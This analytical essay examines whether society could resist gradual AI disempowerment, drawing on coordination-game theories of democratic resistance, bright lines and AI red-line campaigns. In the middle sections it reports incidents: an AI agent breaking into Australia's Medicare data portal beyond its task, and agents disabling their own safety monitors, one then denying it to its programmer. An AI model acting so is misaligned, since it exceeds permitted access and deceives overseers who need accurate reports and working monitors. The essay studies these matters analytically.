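In August 2026 Jedlička argued that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that would determine what happens. He examined the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He considers both technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives events while people mostly watch. He compares this with the history of military technology, in which inventions create new options but people decide whether to use them.

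A natural reply is that competition can drive the process without anyone intending it, because it pushes people to take part even if they dislike the outcome. This partly answers the charge of determinism, since the pressure comes from markets and rival states, which people made and can change. But the reply is much weaker against the particular mechanisms Jedlička lists.

| Mechanism | How it could change the course of events | Does competition supply it? |
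|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe about AI, much as a false rumour can cause a run on a sound bank | No |
| Mobilisation and counter-mobilisation | People who lose from AI organise against it, and people who depend on it organise to defend it | Partly, since it creates winners and losers |
| Lock-in | Early choices, such as whether companies publish their models, become hard to reverse | Partly, since rivals build on the same choices |
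| Divergence between countries | The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently | No, and strong competition would reduce it |
| Attachment and reactance | Some people bond with AI, while others resist it because they feel it threatens their freedom | No |

Most of these mechanisms can slow the process or send it in different directions, while competition mainly speeds it up. Not all of them help Jedlička's case, since lock-in makes a loss of influence harder to undo and attachment can make people welcome it. In a 2026 study that he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Still, knowing why firms delegate isn't enough to know how the people they replace will respond.

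Without a leader, a backlash may even be more likely. An aggrandizer can ask for slightly less than would provoke resistance, and wait if the mood is bad. A thousand competing firms can't do this. If a new AI system makes it profitable for them all to cut staff in the same year, they will probably do so, and nobody can spread the cuts over a decade. The backlash could also come before the technology does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the life of a society that is caused by expecting very advanced AI and that changes how, or whether, the technology develops.

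It is much less clear whether a backlash would succeed. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812) and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he admits that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. He also accepts that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He leaves the question of when each mechanism would be decisive to later research, so his account has a gap much like the one he criticises.

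Competition is most convincing as an explanation when applied to firms in crowded markets, which can quickly go bankrupt. It explains much less about two American examples, Medicare's approval programme and the Transportation Department's plan for drafting rules. Neither agency faced a rival that could put it out of business. Officials wanted savings or speed, and in the Transportation Department's case they also served an administration that wanted to repeal many regulations. States compete with one another, but they rarely disappear because their civil service is slow. For governments, other explanations may fit better, such as collusion among elites or the slow drift of institutions whose rules stay the same.

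The competition argument does help to show what kind of resistance might work. A firm that gives up AI on its own loses customers to its rivals, but it loses much less if they all give it up too. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on the use of AI, and Jedlička mentions the strike as an early sign of resistance. The writers' union negotiates with the major studios as a group, so a studio that accepted the limits knew its main competitors would have to accept them too.

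## Why do citizens need a visible transgression to act together?

Citizens have no equivalent of the union that called the American screenwriters' strike in 2023. When a leader weakens a court, millions of people may object, but they face a coordination problem, in which each person will act only if they expect enough others to act. One influential theory of limited government holds that people overcome this problem by responding to a transgression, an act that breaks a limit on power that citizens recognise. The theory helps to explain why aggrandizers prefer small, legal steps, but it leaves open what people could rally against if no such act ever took place.

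### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the protection of citizens' rights as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler moves first and can respect both groups' rights or transgress against one or both groups. Each group then acquiesces or challenges the ruler. A group loses something by challenging, and the challenge reverses the transgression only if both groups take part.

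A numerical example shows why the ruler has the advantage. Suppose each group earns 10 a year when the ruler leaves it alone, and joining a challenge costs a group 1. The ruler takes 4 from group B and gives 1 of that to group A.

| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | A gets 11, B gets 6 | A gets 11, B gets 5 |
| **A challenges** | A gets 10, B gets 6 | A gets 9, B gets 9 |

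A is better off acquiescing whatever B does. B can work this out, and challenging alone would reduce its payoff from 6 to 5, so B acquiesces too. The ruler keeps 3, although the two groups together could have stopped the theft.

A ruler who takes 4 from both groups runs a bigger risk. Each group then has 6 if neither resists and 9 if both do, so each wants to resist as long as it expects the other to. They might still fail to act together, because a group that expects to resist alone will stay quiet. But A no longer has a reason to side with the ruler, which is why a ruler benefits from dividing the victims.

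The outcome can change if the game repeats every year. Suppose A believes that if it abandons B now, B will never help A in future, and the ruler will then take 4 from both of them every year. By acquiescing, A gets 11 this year and 6 a year afterwards. By helping B, it gets 9 this year and 10 a year afterwards. Helping costs A 2 now and gains it 4 in every later year, so A helps unless it cares so little about the future that it values money next year at less than a third of the same money today. A ruler who expects both groups to resist will leave both alone, so neither group needs to challenge the ruler.

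This good outcome depends on what A believes. If A expects the ruler to keep paying it, betraying B is worth 11 a year forever, and A won't help B. Fearon (2006, *Self-Enforcing Democracy*) finds the same possibility in a larger version of the game and compares it to dictatorships that rely on a few groups, such as the army and big landowners. These groups can remove the ruler together, so the ruler pays them, and everyone else gets nothing.

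An agreed limit helps because, without one, the groups may not even agree on what a transgression is. Suppose A thinks that rulers must never raise taxes without parliament's consent, and B thinks that they must never close churches. When the ruler closes B's churches, A sees an ordinary policy that it doesn't mind, and doesn't feel that it has betrayed anyone by staying out of the quarrel. If the two groups have publicly agreed to a list that contains both acts, A knows that B expects its help, and B knows that A knows this. Both groups then know which acts they are supposed to resist together, even if A cares no more about churches than it did before.

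Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament's leaders replaced James II. The Bill of Rights then barred the monarch from, among other things, suspending laws or levying taxes without Parliament's consent. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) adds that constitutions often come out of such crises. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists clear public limits on the ruler as the first of three conditions for a constitution that enforces itself. The other two are that ruler and citizens both gain from the bargain, and that it serves every group with political weight. In the example above, a bargain that left out B would not stop the ruler from robbing B.

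The same reasoning applies to resistance short of rebellion. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce rules by refusing to cooperate with those who break them, but only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. They think this works best when the standard is clear, stable, open and universal. Officials also need such a standard. A police officer who is the only one to refuse an order to beat prisoners may lose their job, but if the whole force refuses, the order fails. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that well-publicised human rights laws can limit governments by leading each official to expect the others to refuse.

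### Why discontent is not enough

In Weingast's game, everyone sees what the ruler does. Fearon, who published a later version of his paper in 2011, asks what happens when each person sees only how they themselves are doing. He starts from the puzzle of what elections are for. If the threat of rebellion is strong enough to make a leader hold elections, people could presumably use the same threat to get good policies directly.

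In his model, a ruler receives a fixed sum each year, shares some of it among the citizens and keeps the rest. Citizens can protest at a cost, and the ruler loses office if enough of them protest at once. Suppose the sum is 100, and money next year is worth 90 per cent of the same money now. If everyone can see how the ruler divides the sum, citizens can hold the ruler to keeping 10 a year and share the other 90. Keeping 10 a year for ever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 today, the same as taking everything once and then losing office. If the citizens demanded more, the ruler would do better by taking everything.

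Now suppose each citizen sees only their own share. The ruler can safely cut one citizen's share to nothing, because that citizen can't remove the ruler alone and nobody else knows what happened. The ruler can then do the same to each of the others. Fearon proves that if people react only to what they received that year, and protests do not break out in normal times, the ruler ends up giving nothing to anyone and stays safe even if every citizen is furious.

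In theory, citizens could solve this problem by agreeing that if even one person protests, everyone will join in. But in a country of millions, nobody notices a protest by one person, and the police can quietly suppress a small one. Fearon shows that if outsiders can see a protest only when more than one person takes part, the peaceful outcomes are again those in which citizens get nothing. Organised groups such as trade unions or churches may do better, because they can pool what their members know and make a protest large enough to see.

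Elections are the other solution, and they work in two ways. First, people know in advance when the next election is due, so if the day passes without one, everyone learns of it at the same moment. Second, people whose share has shrunk vote against the ruler, and they can see from the total how many others have had the same experience. If the ruler loses and refuses to leave, everyone can see that too. People who could never have coordinated over their many private grievances can coordinate over either transgression.

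Elections also spare people some pointless rebellions. Times can be bad because the ruler is stealing or because the harvest failed, and people often can't tell which. In a version of Fearon's model with a single citizen, the citizen must sometimes rebel against an honest ruler, since a ruler who could always blame bad luck would have no reason to be honest. With elections, the citizen can vote the ruler out instead, and the ruler leaves because staying would bring on a rebellion. Suppose bad luck strikes one year in ten, a rebellion lowers the citizen's payoff by 20, and the other numbers are as before. The citizen's average gain is then 70.9 a year without elections and 72.9 with them. The difference of 2 is the average yearly loss from rebelling once a decade.

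### What everyone knows that everyone knows

In all these models, people's knowledge that a ruler has broken a limit matters, but common knowledge of it matters even more. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose the miners' union and the teachers' union would each strike over a rigged election, but only if it expected the other to join, because the police will arrest the leaders of a union that strikes alone. An election clerk secretly shows the miners proof of the fraud, and later secretly shows it to the teachers. The miners don't know that the teachers have seen it, so they expect the teachers to work, and they go to work too. The clerk then tells the miners that the teachers have seen the proof, but the teachers don't know about this second conversation. They still expect the miners to work, so they go to work themselves,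 and the miners, foreseeing this, do the same. Each further secret message removes one doubt but leaves another. If the clerk instead reads out the proof on television while both unions watch in the same hall, none of these doubts remain, because each union can see the other watching.

A bright line is a limit so clear that everyone can see when someone crosses it and knows that others see it too, so it has the same effect as the broadcast. One example is "The president must hold an election in May." "The president must not put undue pressure on newspapers" is too vague to be a bright line, even though such pressure may do more harm in the long run than a postponed election.

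Fearon recognised that this creates a weakness. Elected rulers often undermine democracy "in steps any one of which is too small to provide a clear signal". They accuse an opponent of a crime, buy a television station, or add votes in a few districts without making it obvious that they would otherwise have lost. His main example was Vladimir Putin's Russia, in 2006. Each citizen gets a slightly different impression of how bad things are, so people are again like the citizens who could see only their own shares.

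### Acts that might be legal

A small step can be dangerous because people fail to respond to it. Ingham (2025) argues in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* that it can also weaken their response to later, larger steps.

Forbearance is restraint in using powers one legally has. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt popularized the idea in their 2018 book *How Democracies Die*, which defines it as avoiding acts that respect the letter of the law but obviously violate its spirit. Ingham thinks this definition explains too little when it covers the breaking of unwritten democratic norms. In Britain, for example, the monarch could legally appoint anyone as prime minister, but by convention picks someone who can command a majority in the House of Commons. If the monarch stopped doing so, that would itself be democratic decay rather than a cause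 of it.

He instead defines forbearance as officials avoiding acts of uncertain legitimacy. These acts comply with democratic rules, but their compliance is not common knowledge or close to it. Compliance is close to common knowledge when almost everyone who has heard of the act is confident that it is legitimate, is confident that almost everyone else thinks so, and so on. People don't need to know any constitutional law for this. When Democrats in Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, virtually no elected Republican questioned the legality of the procedure, so an ordinary voter could safely conclude that it was fine.

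Acts of uncertain legitimacy are damaging because of what they lead people to infer about one another. Ingham assumes that many citizens are conditional defenders of democracy, who will resist a violation if they expect enough others to join them. Others are partisans, who will excuse anything their own side does, and people cannot directly observe who belongs to which group.

Suppose a country has 100 citizens, of whom 60 are conditional defenders who will protest only if they expect at least 50 people to turn out. Everyone believes there are about 60 defenders, so a cancelled election would bring them all onto the streets. Before trying that, the ruler does something of doubtful legality. Thirty of the defenders think it breaks the rules and object. The other thirty think it is lawful and do nothing. Each half now suspects that many people in the other half are mere partisans, and everyone's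 estimate of the number of real defenders falls to 45. A year later, the ruler cancels the election. All 60 defenders are as attached to democracy as before, recognise the transgression and would like to resist it, but each expects at most 45 people to come, so they all stay at home.

Ingham's main case is the Senate Republicans' refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court. No written rule required hearings, and Senate Democrats had earlier left some of President Bush's lower-court nominees without hearings, so the unwritten rule may already have lapsed. Ingham's argument doesn't depend on whether it had. Some people saw an abuse of power and others saw ordinary politics, and both could conclude that their opponents had no principles. Holding hearings would have annoyed many Republicans, but almost nobody would have called it unconstitutional.

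By this argument, an aspiring autocrat has a reason to seek out acts that are only doubtfully transgressions, since each one divides the people who might later resist. Such acts also put honest officials in a difficult position. If a candidate tries to intimidate election officials, bringing charges may convince half the country that the prosecution is political, but letting the matter go may encourage the next candidate to try the same thing. Ingham calls this the Democrat's Dilemma, and he doesn't claim that forbearance is always the right answer.

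This is still mostly theory. Ingham suggests survey experiments to test whether people lose confidence in their fellow citizens after watching them accept an abuse, but he doesn't report any. He also notes that an assumption he shares with Fearon, that people are more willing to protest when they expect a larger crowd, might not always hold. He cites a 2019 study of protest in Hong Kong by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, which found that students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought became less likely to march themselves, perhaps because they felt that others would do the job. But that was an annual march, where one more or fewer participant hardly changed anyone's safety. The assumption seems more plausible where protesters go to prison unless the crowd is large.

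### Stolen elections

The post-communist "colour revolutions" are the best-known cases of a clear violation leading to mass protests. Disputed elections set off uprisings in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, and in each country the leader or the leader's chosen successor lost power. In Ukraine, the government's candidate, Viktor Yanukovych, won the official count of the November run-off. Fearon credits reports by domestic and foreign election observers with prompting the mass protests that followed. The Supreme Court then annulled the result, and the opposition's Viktor Yushchenko won the repeat vote in December.

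The timing supports the coordination theory. Ukrainians had complained for years about corruption and pressure on journalists without removing anyone from office. The crowds came within a day or so of the vote count. Their size then encouraged others to join, because a very large protest is fairly safe and, as Fearon remarks of the Orange Revolution, may even be fun.

Fearon also points to how quickly democracy spread at the end of the Cold War. The share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third in 1989 to almost half in 1992. Of 31 transitions in those years, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. So many countries are unlikely to have reached some necessary level of income or education at the same time. It seems more likely that people who watched one government fall realised that their neighbours were watching too, though Fearon does not claim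 that his models explain the spread.

These cases don't show how often fraud leads to protest, because people remember the frauds that brought down governments. Many frauds are never visible enough to test the theory. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers visited a nearly random selection of polling stations. Susan Hyde's study, which Fearon cites, found that the incumbent's share of the vote was almost 6 per cent lower on average at the stations the observers visited. That gap, which no individual voter could have seen, suggests cheating at the other stations.

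Some violations were plainly visible and still failed to produce effective resistance. In April 1992, Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Peru's Congress, and he sent soldiers to close it. Polls showed that a large majority of Peruvians approved. They had lived through hyperinflation and a brutal insurgency, and many of them despised Congress. Everyone could see that Fujimori had broken the constitution and that their neighbours didn't much mind.

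In Belarus in 2020, by contrast, mass protest did not remove the president. Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 per cent of the vote in an election that many Belarusians believed he had rigged, and hundreds of thousands of people protested for weeks. Citizens had clearly solved their coordination problem, which is enough to bring down a ruler in Fearon's model. But the outcome in Belarus also depended on whether the police and soldiers would disobey orders, and they had a coordination problem of their own. They continued to obey.

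Citizens can also act together against a transgression that never happened, if they believe it did. Donald Trump's supporters could not watch the votes being counted in 2020, so their beliefs about the count depended on whom they trusted. Ingham argues that the attack on the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021 is what the theory would predict of people who had become convinced that the election was stolen. A group with its own sources of news can therefore coordinate against an imaginary transgression.

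### Four conditions for a trigger

The models and the cases suggest that an event can bring citizens out together only if it meets four conditions.

The transgression has to be public, so that citizens know others have seen it too. In Fearon's model, citizens who each privately lost their share had plenty of evidence, but they couldn't use it to act together because they didn't know whether others had lost theirs.

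The transgression has to happen at an identifiable time so that people know when to act. An election provides such a moment. A slow decline in the independence of newspapers may be public and serious, but it gives nobody a reason to march this Tuesday rather than next month, and people who choose different days end up protesting alone.

The transgression has to be attributable, meaning that people can say who did it. In both Weingast's and Fearon's games, resistance works because it threatens someone who could have acted otherwise. For example, a crowd outside the presidential palace wants something that the president can grant.

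Finally, the transgression has to break a rule that people already agree on. A written rule may not be enough, as Peru shows. If people start debating what the rule should be only after someone has broken it, it is usually too late for them to act together.

| Event | Public? | Datable? | Attributable? | Breaks a shared rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president cancels a scheduled election | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most democracies |
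| Ukraine's presidential count, 2004 | Yes, once observers had reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fujimori closes Congress, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only weakly, since most people approved |
| Chávez's majority enlarges the Supreme Court, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed, since a legislature can often set a court's size |
| Senate Republicans refuse Garland a hearing, 2016 | Yes | Partly, since the refusal lasted for months | Yes | Disputed |
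| Local officials add a few votes in remote districts | No | Hardly | Often not | Yes |

An aggrandizer needs to undermine only one of the four, and the last is usually the easiest. Chávez's supporters could describe most of his changes as reform, but his opponents lost their support in 2002 over a plan to scrap the constitution, which nobody could call reform.

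## Does AI-driven change offer any bright line?

An aggrandizer has to choose each step carefully so that opponents can't agree to call it a transgression. Firms and ministries that hand decisions to AI rarely need such care, because most of what they do breaks no rule.

### Steps that break no rule

A city might buy software that ranks applicants for social housing. Its housing office might leave a post empty when a caseworker retires, and another caseworker might accept the software's ranking because it looks sensible and there are forty more files to get through. Each step moves a little influence from people to software.

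The purchase mostly meets the first three conditions for a trigger, since there is a public contract with a date and an official's signature. But it fails the fourth, because cities are allowed to buy software. The empty post is harder to see, since offices don't usually announce that they aren't hiring, and it has no obvious date. Only the caseworker knows about the accepted ranking. A resident who disliked all three changes would struggle to name a day on which the city did something wrong.

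A city's purchase of software is better than what an aggrandizer does in one way, because it shouldn't damage citizens' trust in each other. Ingham fears that acts of doubtful legitimacy do damage that trust, but almost everyone accepts that a city may buy software and expects others to accept it too. Citizens could still unite against a real transgression, if there were one.

People may not even have a bad year to complain about if economic growth masks their loss of influence, as Kulveit and colleagues think it could.

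### An illustration: sixty objectors and no protest

Suppose a country has 100 citizens, and a protest succeeds only if at least 60 turn out at once. Each citizen objects when the share of official decisions made by AI passes a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 30 to 90 per cent. If AI makes *s* per cent of the decisions, the number of objectors is 100 × (*s* − 30) / 60.

| Share of official decisions made by AI | People who object | Enough for a successful protest? |
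|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | No |
| 51% | 35 | No |
| 65% | 58 | No |
| 66% | 60 | Just enough |
| 90% | 100 | Yes |

At 66 per cent there are enough objectors, but each of them knows only their own limit. A woman whose limit was 40 per cent has been unhappy for years, but she has seen no protest in that time and may reasonably conclude that few people agree with her. A man whose limit was 66 per cent has only just begun to object. Nothing happened between 65 and 66 per cent that either could have noticed, so all sixty stay at home.

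Knowing how the limits are spread would not help them much unless they also knew the exact share. If they turned out one percentage point too early, only 58 people would come and the protest would fail.

Suppose parliament has announced that AI may make no more than 50 per cent of official decisions, and an audit office publishes the actual share every January. One January the share is 51 per cent. Everyone hears this on the same morning and knows that everyone else has heard it.

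Only 35 people object to 51 per cent automation in itself, so the protest needs another 25 who would tolerate that level but will still defend the limit. The most likely to join are the 25 people whose own limits lie between 51 and 66 per cent. They would be protesting sooner than they wanted, but in a protest that could succeed. Weingast's two groups make a similar bargain when each defends rules that matter mainly to the other. If only ten people are willing to do this, 45 turn out and the protest fails.

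The announced limit gives people a date and a shared rule, which they lacked before. It works here partly because the audit office counts government decisions, so people know whom to protest against. With a similar limit on AI decisions across the whole economy, they would have no obvious target.

### The Australian Medicare breach

A shocking event might unite people even without an announced limit. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.

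Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages. An internal agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Then, between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, it hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

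OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

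According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. Several Australian AI experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach also increased scrutiny of new data centres.

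In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One proposal would make it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the planned standards would require companies to tell the government quickly about "misaligned behavior". OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

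The breach meets the four conditions surprisingly well. Its timing is known almost to the hour. People could hold OpenAI responsible, even though the agent's task was only to research spending. Most people agree that nobody should break into a government's computers, although it is unclear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law. The breach meets the publicity condition least well, because the government learned of it from OpenAI, twelve weeks late.

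Still, the reaction is poor evidence that citizens can coordinate against AI, because the people who acted were mostly ministers, officials and experts. In Fearon's model, citizens need a trigger because the government itself has broken the rules. The Australian government was instead the victim, and it could begin work on new laws without waiting for citizens to coordinate.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

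In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that look more like aggrandizement, because its AI agents weakened systems meant to check on them (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). On 3 October an agent that had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not.

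OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. It couldn't tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

The incidents added to calls for tighter oversight, but they didn't lead to a response like the Australian government's. This isn't very surprising, since they had no outside victim and the rule that the agents broke was OpenAI's own. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the public learned the details from the company's blog post. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incidents, outsiders might never have known about them.

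### Misbehaviour and lost influence

In all these incidents, AI agents did things their operators apparently didn't want, but gradual disempowerment can happen when AI does exactly what people ask. Suppose the agent in Australia had requested the data through the proper channels and written an excellent report on medical spending. Health officials might have relied on the report, asked for another the next year, and eventually let the agent draft the health budget, and none of this would have prompted an apology to the prime minister.

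Australia's planned rules fit the incident that prompted them. They require security controls, outside testing and quick warnings, which should make AI safer to use. But they don't limit how many decisions officials may hand over to AI. They might encourage officials to hand over more, since a city's housing office, for example, will be more comfortable buying software that a regulator has approved.

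However, an accident can turn people against a whole technology. After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors. A bad enough AI accident could similarly lead a country to reconsider how much it delegates to AI.

But nobody can count on such an accident to happen before people have lost much of their influence. And if AI companies get better at preventing misbehaviour, there will be fewer incidents to alarm people, while officials will have better reasons to delegate. Technical progress on safety could therefore remove some of the triggers for resistance to gradual disempowerment. (It would still be a strange reason to want less safe AI.)

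### A promise about military decisions

Governments can also try to set limits before anything goes wrong. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI. It also reported that none of the written statements issued after the talks mentioned the agreement.

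This promise would be an important limit because it concerns the use of force, but it is far from a bright line. Without a written text, the Americans and Chinese can't know whether they understand the promise the same way. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target a machine suggests is involved in the decision, much as a hurried clinician is when approving software's recommendations. And if one side stopped involving people, it would probably do so inside a command centre, where neither the public nor the other government could see it.

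Neither government had published a rule that the public could rally to defend. At the United Nations (UN) that month, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty on weapons that can kill without human control. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability".

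An earlier promise is clearer because it covers one decision and allows no exceptions. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent attempt to agree on limits in advance is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a policy organisation, launched the campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and manage it. Its supporters include more than 300 prominent people, among them 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. They asked governments to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

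The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It gives examples but doesn't endorse any particular line, and it leaves the details to scientists and diplomats. Most of the examples would make good triggers, but they are less useful against a gradual loss of influence.

| Example of a red line | Would a crossing be a distinct event? | Would it limit how much people delegate to AI? |
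|---|---|---|
| AI must not control the launch of nuclear weapons | Yes | Only for that decision |
| Weapons must not kill without meaningful human control | Yes, if people agree on what "meaningful" requires | Only for that decision |
| Nobody may use AI for mass surveillance | Not always, since surveillance can grow by degrees | No, though it would protect people's ability to organise |
| AI must not pose as a human | Yes | No |
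| AI must not copy or greatly improve itself without permission | Yes | No, since people can give permission |
| Nobody may build AI that people can't shut down if they lose control of it | Yes, when someone tries to shut it down | Hardly, since a state could be able to shut AI down but unable to manage without it |

The campaign recognises that harms from AI products aimed at children are cumulative and may not be visible at once, so it proposes an assessment before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. A slow loss of influence probably calls for something similar, since there may be no single act to prohibit. But participants at six workshops in five countries repeatedly raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Loss of control is the closest of these to gradual disempowerment,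 but the campaign's examples concern AI systems that escape human control, not officials who willingly hand over decisions.

In *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding appeal from the end of 2025, CeSIA warned that the Call would quickly lose relevance without further action. CeSIA hoped for a G7 statement in June 2026, a public consultation at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and a General Assembly resolution in September.

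Some diplomacy did move in this direction. Guterres asked for worldwide controls when he opened the Geneva meeting (Global Issues, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

American opposition was a serious obstacle. Two weeks after Türk's speech, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a global system for controlling AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in".

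The American position had already hardened in 2025, when the United States was one of five countries to vote against holding further talks on military AI, according to United Nations records. The General Assembly approved the talks with 167 votes in favor. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On 24 November 2026, about five weeks before the Call's deadline, Guterres was still urging countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI.

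### Can an invented limit hold?

Such limits could still work, even though people haven't agreed on any so far. People often treat a fairly arbitrary number as a serious limit once they have agreed on it. A person's judgement doesn't suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday, but in most democracies a government that turned away nineteen-year-old voters would face outrage. Ingham suspects that people can more easily agree on whether an act is legitimate when this depends on a written rule rather than an informal norm. That is a reason to write a limit down even if the exact figure is debatable.

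Governments can also limit things that grow gradually. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The choice of a half was arbitrary, but when governments later revised the target, they tightened it to a complete phase-out. It helped that a tonne of these chemicals is easy to define and that relatively few companies made them.

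A dispute in early 2026 shows how a written limit can turn a contract negotiation into a public issue. The AI company Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and, according to the *Global Call*, refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from the contract. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. Without the written restrictions, they would have had no specific demand to oppose. The letter also showed each signer that others agreed, which private objections could not have done.

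Some proposals rely less on a public reaction. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues between AI scientists, would require developers to demonstrate in advance that their systems will not cross the lines. This could stop a dangerous system before citizens had a reason to protest. It is less clear what a developer would have to demonstrate about delegation, since one company can't know how many decisions its customers will eventually hand over to AI.

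It may also be hard to agree on the right number. Some AI companies have set thresholds for how much AI may speed up AI research before they need stronger safeguards. CeSIA complains that OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is twofold. A threefold acceleration would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Both companies have capable experts, but the numbers have no natural break at which to set a threshold.

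Even an agreed numerical limit can be easy to change. The US Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit more than seventy times since 1960. Each change is at least a public decision with a date and people who voted for it, so opponents know when to oppose it. But a legislature may lawfully change its own limit, and the debt has kept growing.

A ministry might not need to change the number if it can change what counts as an AI decision. Suppose the audit office in the 100-person country reports that AI made 51 per cent of official decisions. The ministry replies that the true figure is 44 per cent, because clerks approved many of the decisions that the auditors counted. Some citizens believe the auditors and protest, while others believe the ministry and stay at home, and each side suspects the other of bad faith. Because of the limit, a routine software purchase has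 become the kind of doubtful act that Ingham warns about. A badly defined limit could therefore do more harm than no limit.

Complete bans avoid some of this trouble. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that armies can agree on "no gas" more easily than on "some gas", because "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and when. A country could likewise reserve certain decisions for people, such as sending someone to prison or taking a child into care. If a court then let a machine pass a sentence, people could identify the case, the date and the court responsible.

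Such a list would protect the most important decisions but not the many smaller ones. It would also have the same weakness as the promise about military decisions. A judge who signs whatever sentence the software proposes has technically made the decision, and the defendant may be unable to tell how much thought the judge gave it.

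## Do people stop noticing a slow loss?

A rule that only judges may pass sentence is less useful if nobody remembers what judges used to do. Suppose a new judge joins a court where everyone already signs the sentences that software proposes. She may not think she is giving anything up, because she has never seen a colleague decide a sentence any other way. This is an example of a shifting baseline, in which people's sense of what is normal changes, so they compare each new loss with the most recent state instead of the original one.

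### Three reasons for silence

Daniel Pauly argued in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and so uses a lower baseline. Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old stories more seriously, such as one about a Danish fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept tangling in his mackerel nets. A young biologist who has never seen tuna in those waters might not think of them as missing.

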